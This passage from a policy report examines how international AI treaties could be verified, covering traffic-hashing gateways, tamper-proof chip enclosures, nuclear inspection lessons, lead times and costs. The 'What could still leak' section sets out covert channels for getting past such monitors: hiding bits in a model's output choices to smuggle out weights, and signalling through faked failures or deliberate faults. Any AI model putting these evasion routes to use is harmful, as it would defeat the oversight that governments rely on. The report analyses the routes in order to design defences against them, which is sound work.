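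Hashes can leak secrets if they cover too little text. AI models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a standard template, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the match. Longer sequences are much harder to guess. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each one, a specialised chip running for a month could try every sequence of up to about seven tokens. The paper recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

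### What exists so far

Nobody has built the gateway. The only measurement comes from a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. If every token travelled in its own 200-byte message, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out about 320 gigabits per second, or about 8,000 times as much as the simulation handled.

This gap is less worrying than it looks, because Python is slow and faster versions of the main parts exist. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable network switch to rewrite headers on 100-gigabit links. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 network taps to timestamp and record its traffic. The gateway paper calculates that 12 hashing circuits could process about 410 gigabits per second while using 13% of a mid-range FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after delivery. An FPGA is also harder to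 sabotage at the factory, because a saboteur there can't know where the buyer will put the hashing circuit.

The hard part is combining these components so that two hostile states can rely on them. The switch at Rice, for example, was designed on the assumption that one party could trust it. Nobody has yet built a header-rewriting gateway directly into an FPGA's circuits.

In the same example, the operator would also have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of data for a year of output in the worst case. Sending several tokens per message and compressing the files would greatly reduce this.

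### What could still leak

The largest leak is through the AI model's own answers. A model can often give several slightly different answers to a question, so the operator could choose among them to encode a message. Re-running the model exposes most such choices. But rounding differences between machines force the verifier to tolerate small deviations, which leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that allows

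200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10^7 bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes that every GPU is fully busy and that the operator controls every answer. Even at a hundredth of that rate, the model would be out in less than eight months.

Making the model's output exactly repeatable would close most of this gap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published software in April 2026 that does this for one of its large models, reportedly with little loss of speed.

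The operator could also fake hardware failures to send hidden messages. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 real failures a day, and the operator could encode about 13 bits in each failure by choosing where an answer breaks off. That adds up to little more than a kilobit a day, which is too little to steal a model but enough for a short military message.

A more basic limitation is that the gateway can't capture what the chips send one another, so an operator could train a forbidden model and keep using it inside the building. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* considers adding taps to the internal network. Those links carry so much data that the verifier would probably have to record only random samples. Many of the shortest links are also copper, and a passive splitter can't copy their signals. Tapping them would require extra electronics or a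 switch chip modified with the vendor's help. In Nvidia's systems that vendor could be Nvidia, so verification would again depend on a chip maker, which the gateway avoids.

The verifier could also fill a machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and then request pieces of that data without warning. A machine that had secretly kept space free would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a nearby probe might detect the delay. Amodo Design, a British engineering company, has begun experiments with wiping memory this way, but nobody appears to have shown that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

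All of this also assumes that data can leave the building only through the tapped cables. Someone would have to guard against hidden radios, signals on the power line and people carrying out hard drives.

### Three machines that must agree

The cluster that re-runs the operator's work raises the same question of trust, and it is much more complicated than a gateway. Cankaya's working paper proposes at least three small clusters inside the operator's data centre. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. All three receive the same data, and a result leaves the building only if the clusters agree.

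Each side would still need fast AI chips to repeat the calculations, and it might not trust those either. The working paper therefore proposes separating the heavy calculation from the final comparison. The fast chip receives the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so a rigged chip couldn't just copy it. A small, simple processor then compares the chip's result with the claimed answer.

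A state could still cheat if it found a way to defeat every layer at once, and it could practise in secret on a copy of the equipment. But it would have to succeed every time. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain, cheating doesn't pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

This only deters a state that thinks the others will recognise its cheating. A failed check might also come from a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but excusing every fault would let the host pass off cheating as breakdowns. A malicious machine can also use faults to leak secrets, since it can send one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the other machines. The working paper proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults and a procedure for investigating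 them, but it leaves the procedure to later work. This is a serious omission because a dispute between governments would start over that procedure.

### A sealed box around each chip

The on-chip approach is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* develops the idea of sealing a guarantee processor into a tamper-proof box with each AI chip. The processor would encrypt and sign the data leaving the box so that only the intended recipient could read it. It could also enforce rules, such as a treaty limit on how many other chips it can connect to.

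The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets two main requirements. Even highly sophisticated tampering should not get around the mechanism without permanently disabling the chip, and governments should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. If both states had to sign every change, neither could loosen the rules for itself or use an update to shut down the other's chips.

Unlike a gateway, FlexHEG could stop a forbidden computation instead of recording evidence for later, and it could catch work whose results never leave the building. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see international governance as the area where FlexHEG's advantages are most distinctive.

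Both states would have to trust the same processor. Its designers want to publish the design, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing that design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. It also suggests a certification process like FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for security hardware, but China would have little reason to accept an American certificate by itself.

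Scans may not be enough either. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the dopants, the impurities that control how a transistor conducts electricity. This sabotage adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so it is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited in the gateway paper, concluded that no single inspection technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Cankaya therefore recommends that the field put much less effort into chips that two rival states can both trust. That recommendation seems right for a treaty that has to work soon. FlexHEG could still be useful between allies, or as an extra layer alongside a gateway.

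The 2024 memo forecast compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Parts of a system exist, but nobody appears to have published a complete one. TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h says they will stop attackers from extracting data or disabling on-chip controls. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, presented a mechanism that destroys an AI chip when a sensor detects tampering. The talk reported good results, but a treaty would also need false alarms to be very rare, because each would ruin an expensive chip and could look like sabotage.

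Most of the known funding comes from philanthropists. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in expected grants: $2.7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute and $400,000 from Blake Borgeson. The recommended grants included $1.23 million for Amodo Design, $1.34 million for two projects at Earendil and $461,000 for TamperSec. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the series of reports that includes Aarne and Petrie's. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers another $2–10 million for hardware verification and mentions a US–China treaty as one possible use. Amodo has since also begun research on network taps.

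### What nuclear inspections can teach

Nuclear arms-control researchers have the same problem with radiation detectors. The host needs to know that the detector won't reveal how the warhead works, and the inspector needs to know that a "pass" is genuine. One approach is to build several identical copies of a simple detector. The inspector picks one at random to use and takes others apart. If the host has rigged one of ten copies, the inspector has only a 10% chance of using it. If the host has rigged all ten, the first one the inspector takes apart should reveal the tampering.

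This works only if taking the device apart would reveal tampering. According to Cankaya's working paper, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. That is a good reason to rely on a glass splitter instead of a processor.

Even with good instruments, inspectors can miss activity that a state doesn't declare, as happened in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency's routine inspections there covered only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. After the war, inspectors discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha, the same complex they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in the countries that accept it.

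Gateways on declared data centres would be useless against an undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for dangerous AI falls. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. A hidden site with 2,000 chips would be far over that limit but might look like an ordinary building from above. The treaty would also rely on intelligence agencies, electricity records, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites.

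Iraq also shows the danger of the opposite mistake, acting on a false accusation. In 2003 the United States went to war partly over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. An unusual power bill or a failed hash check should lead to an inspection before anyone treats it as proof of cheating.

Most of the differences between AI and nuclear technology make AI harder to inspect. A finished computation leaves no trace unless someone recorded it, whereas enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect long afterwards. A data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work by loading different software. A gateway also handles the secret data itself, while a radiation detector measures an object from outside.

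The small number of chip makers does make it easier to track every new chip from the factory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors who did this would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

### Who would make the devices?

Each possible manufacturer would worry at least one side:

| Who makes the device | What the host might fear | What the inspecting state might fear |
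|---|---|---|
| The host | Little | False reports of compliance |
| The inspecting state | Spying | Tampering after installation |
| Both, jointly | A backdoor added by the other side | A backdoor added by the other side |
| An international body | Staff who secretly work for the other side | Staff who secretly work for the other side |
| Each side makes its own, and they check each other | Leaks through deliberate faults | Cheating disguised as faults |

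Harack and colleagues propose putting simple, narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres and running the confidential checks in a separate, shared data centre that both sides have verified. Both sides would inspect the hardware and the code. The researchers think this could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable within a few years, but only with serious investment.

Joint manufacture suits the simple devices much better than it suits the AI chips in the shared data centre. For the chips, it would be safer for each side to bring its own machines and compare the results.

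The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a US–China Executive Council at the top and a technical body to coordinate verification. It also supports independent checks by both countries, so neither would have to rely on the technical body alone. Even without making any processors, such a body could write the specifications, buy fibre splitters from several suppliers, keep a stock from which either side picks samples to take apart, and choose who provides the third cluster.

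Argentina and Brazil, which once had rival nuclear programmes, offer a precedent for a joint body. In 1991 they created an agency through which each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) cites the agreement that the two countries and their agency signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency that December. But Argentina and Brazil were already becoming friendlier, which makes them an optimistic model for the United States and China.

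### Is anyone in China working on this?

The Future of Life Institute initiated a two-day workshop in Berkeley, where about 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits discussed what to build first. They mostly agreed on a system in which the operator declares its work and the verifier checks it with off-chip devices and a cluster that can send out very little information. Neither side would need to trust the other's chips. The participants did not agree on how much a working system would change political leaders' decisions.

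The participants, who were observing from outside, thought that mainland China had a small but growing AI safety community and almost nobody working on verification for treaties. They couldn't tell whether Chinese AI companies were unconcerned about the risks or just cautious in public. Chinese leaders have at least acknowledged the danger of a race. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against "disorderly competition" in AI. DeepSeek's work on repeatable output also shows that Chinese engineers have some of the skills needed for verification, even if they developed them for other reasons.

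A shortage of Chinese specialists would be a particular problem for the gateway, because its security depends on each side making and checking its own parts. Without its own experts, China would have to rely on foreign researchers' assurances that the design was safe. Even outside China, the gateway has had little independent scrutiny, since Cankaya wrote or co-wrote all three of the main studies behind it. More people work in the wider field. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May, although it also covered subjects such as confidential testing of AI models for companies.

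Chinese researchers could start without a frontier data centre. The gateway paper suggests that a realistic demonstration could consist of one server running an AI model, one gateway and one server for verification. An American and a Chinese university could each build the parts for its own side, connect them and spend a few months trying to cheat.

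## Who pays, and how soon could each kind of mechanism be ready?

Two universities could build and test a small gateway within months. Adding a new circuit to the world's AI chips would take years, because designers would have to include it in a future chip and data centres would then have to replace their existing chips.

### How long would each layer take?

| What changes | Estimated lead time | Which chips it could reach |
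|---|---|---|
| Firmware or software | One to two months; perhaps six for a complete location-checking system | New and installed chips with suitable security features |
| The circuit board, with a small extra controller | A few months | New boards |
| The server, with a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure | One to three years | New and installed chips |
| The chip itself | Two to three years until the first sales | New chips |
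| The chip itself, to count operations | 18 months to four years, then four more years to spread | New chips |

The figures for firmware (one to two months) and circuit boards are one author's rough estimates, based on experience and conversations with semiconductor companies. Firmware is quick partly because a manufacturer can change it at almost any point in production. The time for circuit boards varies more, because adding a small controller is fairly easy but changing the memory depends on parts that are in short supply.

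The same author expects changes to the chip itself to take more than two years. Transformer estimates two to three years for major changes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites sources that estimate Nvidia takes three years to go from design to rollout, though Nvidia does not publish its schedule. If Nvidia started work in December 2026, the first chips with a new verification circuit would appear between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029.

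AI could shorten the design work. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), by the developers of an AI agent that designs chips, says that teams of hundreds of people normally take 18 to 36 months to get a new chip ready for manufacturing. The agent designed an AI accelerator in 80 hours. The developers have an interest in presenting it favorably. Faster design also wouldn't shorten the time needed to make the chips, test them against attackers and install them.

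Installation could take longest. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip counters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work started in December 2026, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari worries that advanced chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in a few companies by then, which would make it much harder for any group of governments to require the counters everywhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a shorter estimate of two to five years to design more secure chips and replace most of the installed stock with them. Even two years would be too long for an agreement that governments wanted to start in 2027.

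### What about the chips already in use?

Firmware can help only if the chip already has a protected key and somewhere safe to run the check. Replacing chips that lack these would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate would cost about $600 billion, which no government is likely to pay for verification alone.

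Waiting for old chips to wear out is cheaper, and their share of the world's computing power will fall as companies install faster ones. If total computing power doubled every year, today's chips would provide only a sixteenth of it after four years. But they could still do everything they can do now. Ten thousand H100s, for example, would be enough to cross the EU's threshold within 90 days. A treaty with a fixed limit would therefore have to cover old chips for as long as they worked.

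O'Gara and colleagues argue that this makes retrofits especially valuable. A secure processor in a sealed enclosure could reach existing servers in one to three years, with less help from the chip's designer. It could also cover countries that are not allowed to buy the newest chips. According to *Technical Options*, however, an attacker may find it easier to separate an added device from the chip than to remove a built-in one. An enclosure can also stop the owner's staff from repairing a broken chip. A gateway on the network cables avoids both problems because it covers a whole data centre without touching the chips, but it can monitor only the data that enters and leaves.

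### The price of a location check

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* estimates that the firmware for ping-based location checks would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. It expects chip makers to provide both. Transformer reports that the server estimate is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year.

The 2024 IAPS report cited in *Near-Term Verification Methods* is much more optimistic, estimating that the whole system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, with several dozen landmarks at most. A footnote gives "extremely tentative" figures of $1,500–3,000 to set up each server and $2,000–6,500 a year to run it. The higher estimate seems safer for budgeting, because honest owners will often fail the check unless a landmark is nearby. Renting servers from cloud companies could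 reduce the cost, and the H100 prototype ran on rented Google servers.

Either way, the cost is tiny compared with chip sales. Spread over 20.2 million chips, $12.5 million a year is about 62 cents per chip. It is about half a percent of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper chips in China in a single quarter of 2026. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), by Alvarez & Marsal, a consulting firm that advises on verification, cites a projection of more than $1 trillion in new demand for AI infrastructure through 2027.

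These low costs help explain why pings did so well compared with inspections in CSET's simulations. But the estimates cover only firmware and servers. Someone would also have to pay the people who investigate chips that stop replying.

### The price of verifying use

Nobody appears to have published the price of a complete system for verifying what chips compute. The best available figures are for the gateway. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. It estimates that the storage the operator would need would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Nobody has built the device yet, and the estimates leave out the secure cluster, the guards and the inspectors.

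Lost speed could cost more than the verification equipment. A data centre with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each has $3 billion worth of chips, so slowing them all by 1% would waste the equivalent of $30 million of hardware. Some methods have a far larger overhead. OPEN-1B's exactly repeatable training was about five times as expensive as usual.

For on-chip mechanisms, the main cost is designing the chip. *Design Conductor 2.0* puts the total for a new leading-edge chip at more than $400 million. Nvidia would spend most of that anyway on its next generation, so adding a verification circuit would cost much less. O'Gara and colleagues think it plausible that such features would not raise a chip's price by a large percentage. The bigger risk for Nvidia is a flaw in the new circuit, which could delay a product worth billions and force Nvidia to make another set of masks, the patterns used to print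 the chip. A set costs more than $30 million for the most advanced process.

### Why chip makers may do too little

Nvidia could easily afford to run location checks on every chip it sells. But the benefits of catching a smuggler go mostly to the US government and its allies, while Nvidia pays for the system and may lose a buyer.

It could also lose honest customers who dislike American monitoring. At $30,000 a chip, losing about 420 sales would cut revenue by as much as the most expensive landmark network costs in a year. Chip makers therefore probably resist more because they fear losing foreign buyers than because of what the servers cost. Huawei is competing for those buyers. In April 2026, its cloud business began offering AI models in nine more countries, including Singapore, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, according to Alvarez & Marsal.

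The problem is worse for equipment that would verify a treaty. Countries that felt safer would benefit even if they had paid nothing towards the research, and until there is a treaty, the equipment has no buyer. Yet some of the work has to start well before negotiations do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* lists sealed guarantee processors, data centres that both sides trust, chip tracking and strong protection for model weights among the things that need early preparation.

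### Mandates and export licences

A mandate would stop American chip makers from undercutting each other by omitting verification, although it would not bind Huawei. A mandate suits location checks, which need little new technology and would satisfy the Chip Security Act. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues on rebuilding.tech that requiring less mature features on every exported chip could backfire, because some need years more research to be secure without slowing the chip or making it too expensive.

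Burga proposes rewarding those features with easier exports. When he wrote in May 2025, a licence exception let companies in many countries each import up to 1,700 H100s a year. He would have cut the limit to 200 where smuggling was a concern, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. Chips with location checks could have qualified 60 days after the rule was published, and chips that could be slowed down in forbidden places could have qualified after ten months.

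At Burga's price of about $25,000 a chip, the reward of 1,500 extra chips would have been worth $37.5 million a year for each customer that wanted them, three times the highest cost estimate for the landmark network. The government has since rescinded most of the rules he wrote about, but it could offer the same bargain under their replacement.

One precedent is a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major US cloud providers now offer services that meet that standard. But encryption was already a mature technology, so this is a better precedent for location checks than for circuits that nobody has designed.

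BIS also lacks the staff to test new security features. Burga proposes requiring chip makers to prove that their features work, while the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology give BIS technical help. The evidence would be more convincing if BIS also let outsiders attack the chips before it certified them.

Some buyers have already accepted verification to get chips. KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, runs its Shaheen III supercomputer under controls based on the conditions of its US export licence. Alvarez & Marsal presents these controls and G42's assurance framework as proof that verification need not slow AI projects down. The firm is not neutral, because it is KAUST's security consultant and its team helped design the system underlying G42's framework while working at another company. It also acknowledges that both projects had individually negotiated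 licence terms, years of planning and support from heads of state, which most buyers would not have.

### Public money and philanthropy

Governments could also demand verification features in the chips they buy, and Britain has the money to try this on a small scale. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* announced £250 million for buying specialised chips as the technology matures, and £120 million to help British companies design and test new ones. At least £20 million of the £120 million will expand a testing laboratory run by the research agency ARIA and an organisation called CommonAI. The government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* says AI systems need to be secure by design, with hardware playing a critical role. The money is for chips in general, but the government could attach verification conditions to it. These conditions would influence British start-ups far more than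 Nvidia, whose other customers spend much more.

ARIA's largest related programme, Safeguarded AI, is about software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes £59 million for the programme, including £2.5–3.5 million for each team that uses AI to improve cyber defence. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is developing tools that AI agents can use to write software and prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Such tools might help remove mistakes from a chip's firmware or a gateway's code, but they would not show that the factory had made the chip as designed.

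Private donors have funded hardware verification directly, but with much smaller amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's FlexHEG grants and Longview Philanthropy's offer total at most $14.1 million, less than 4% of the cost of designing one leading-edge chip. That money could pay for several prototypes of external devices, so the gateway is a better use of philanthropic money than a new processor.

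Baker and colleagues also suggest that AI safety institutes and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fund pilot projects and teams that try to break the equipment. Public funding makes particular sense for those teams, because a company has little reason to publish how its own product fails.

### Selling verification to customers

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows that customers will accept some verification in a product they want for other reasons. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that owners of large fleets commonly track their chips' performance anyway. Nvidia can therefore spread the cost of the location feature across a product that saves its customers money.

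Customers might also pay for theft protection. Mobile networks can already block phones whose identity numbers are on a list of stolen devices, and IAPS suggests that location checks could help find stolen AI chips. But smugglers usually buy their chips and will not report them stolen. A feature that let Nvidia disable stolen chips would also look like a kill switch to foreign governments.

Confidential computing has the strongest commercial appeal. A hospital might pay extra to rent chips from a cloud company that cannot read its patients' records, and an AI developer might do so to protect its model weights. Baker and colleagues note that some security features needed for verification are already common because they improve cybersecurity. But these customers mainly want protection from hackers and the cloud company's staff, so they have little reason to pay for chips that can withstand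 months of physical attack by their owner. A government that needed such chips would have to pay for the extra protection or require it by law.

Companies that sell location checks, such as GeoComply, expect a larger market if Congress passes the Chip Security Act. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that these checks would probably become the main way of monitoring chips under the act, though exporters might choose a cheaper permitted method.
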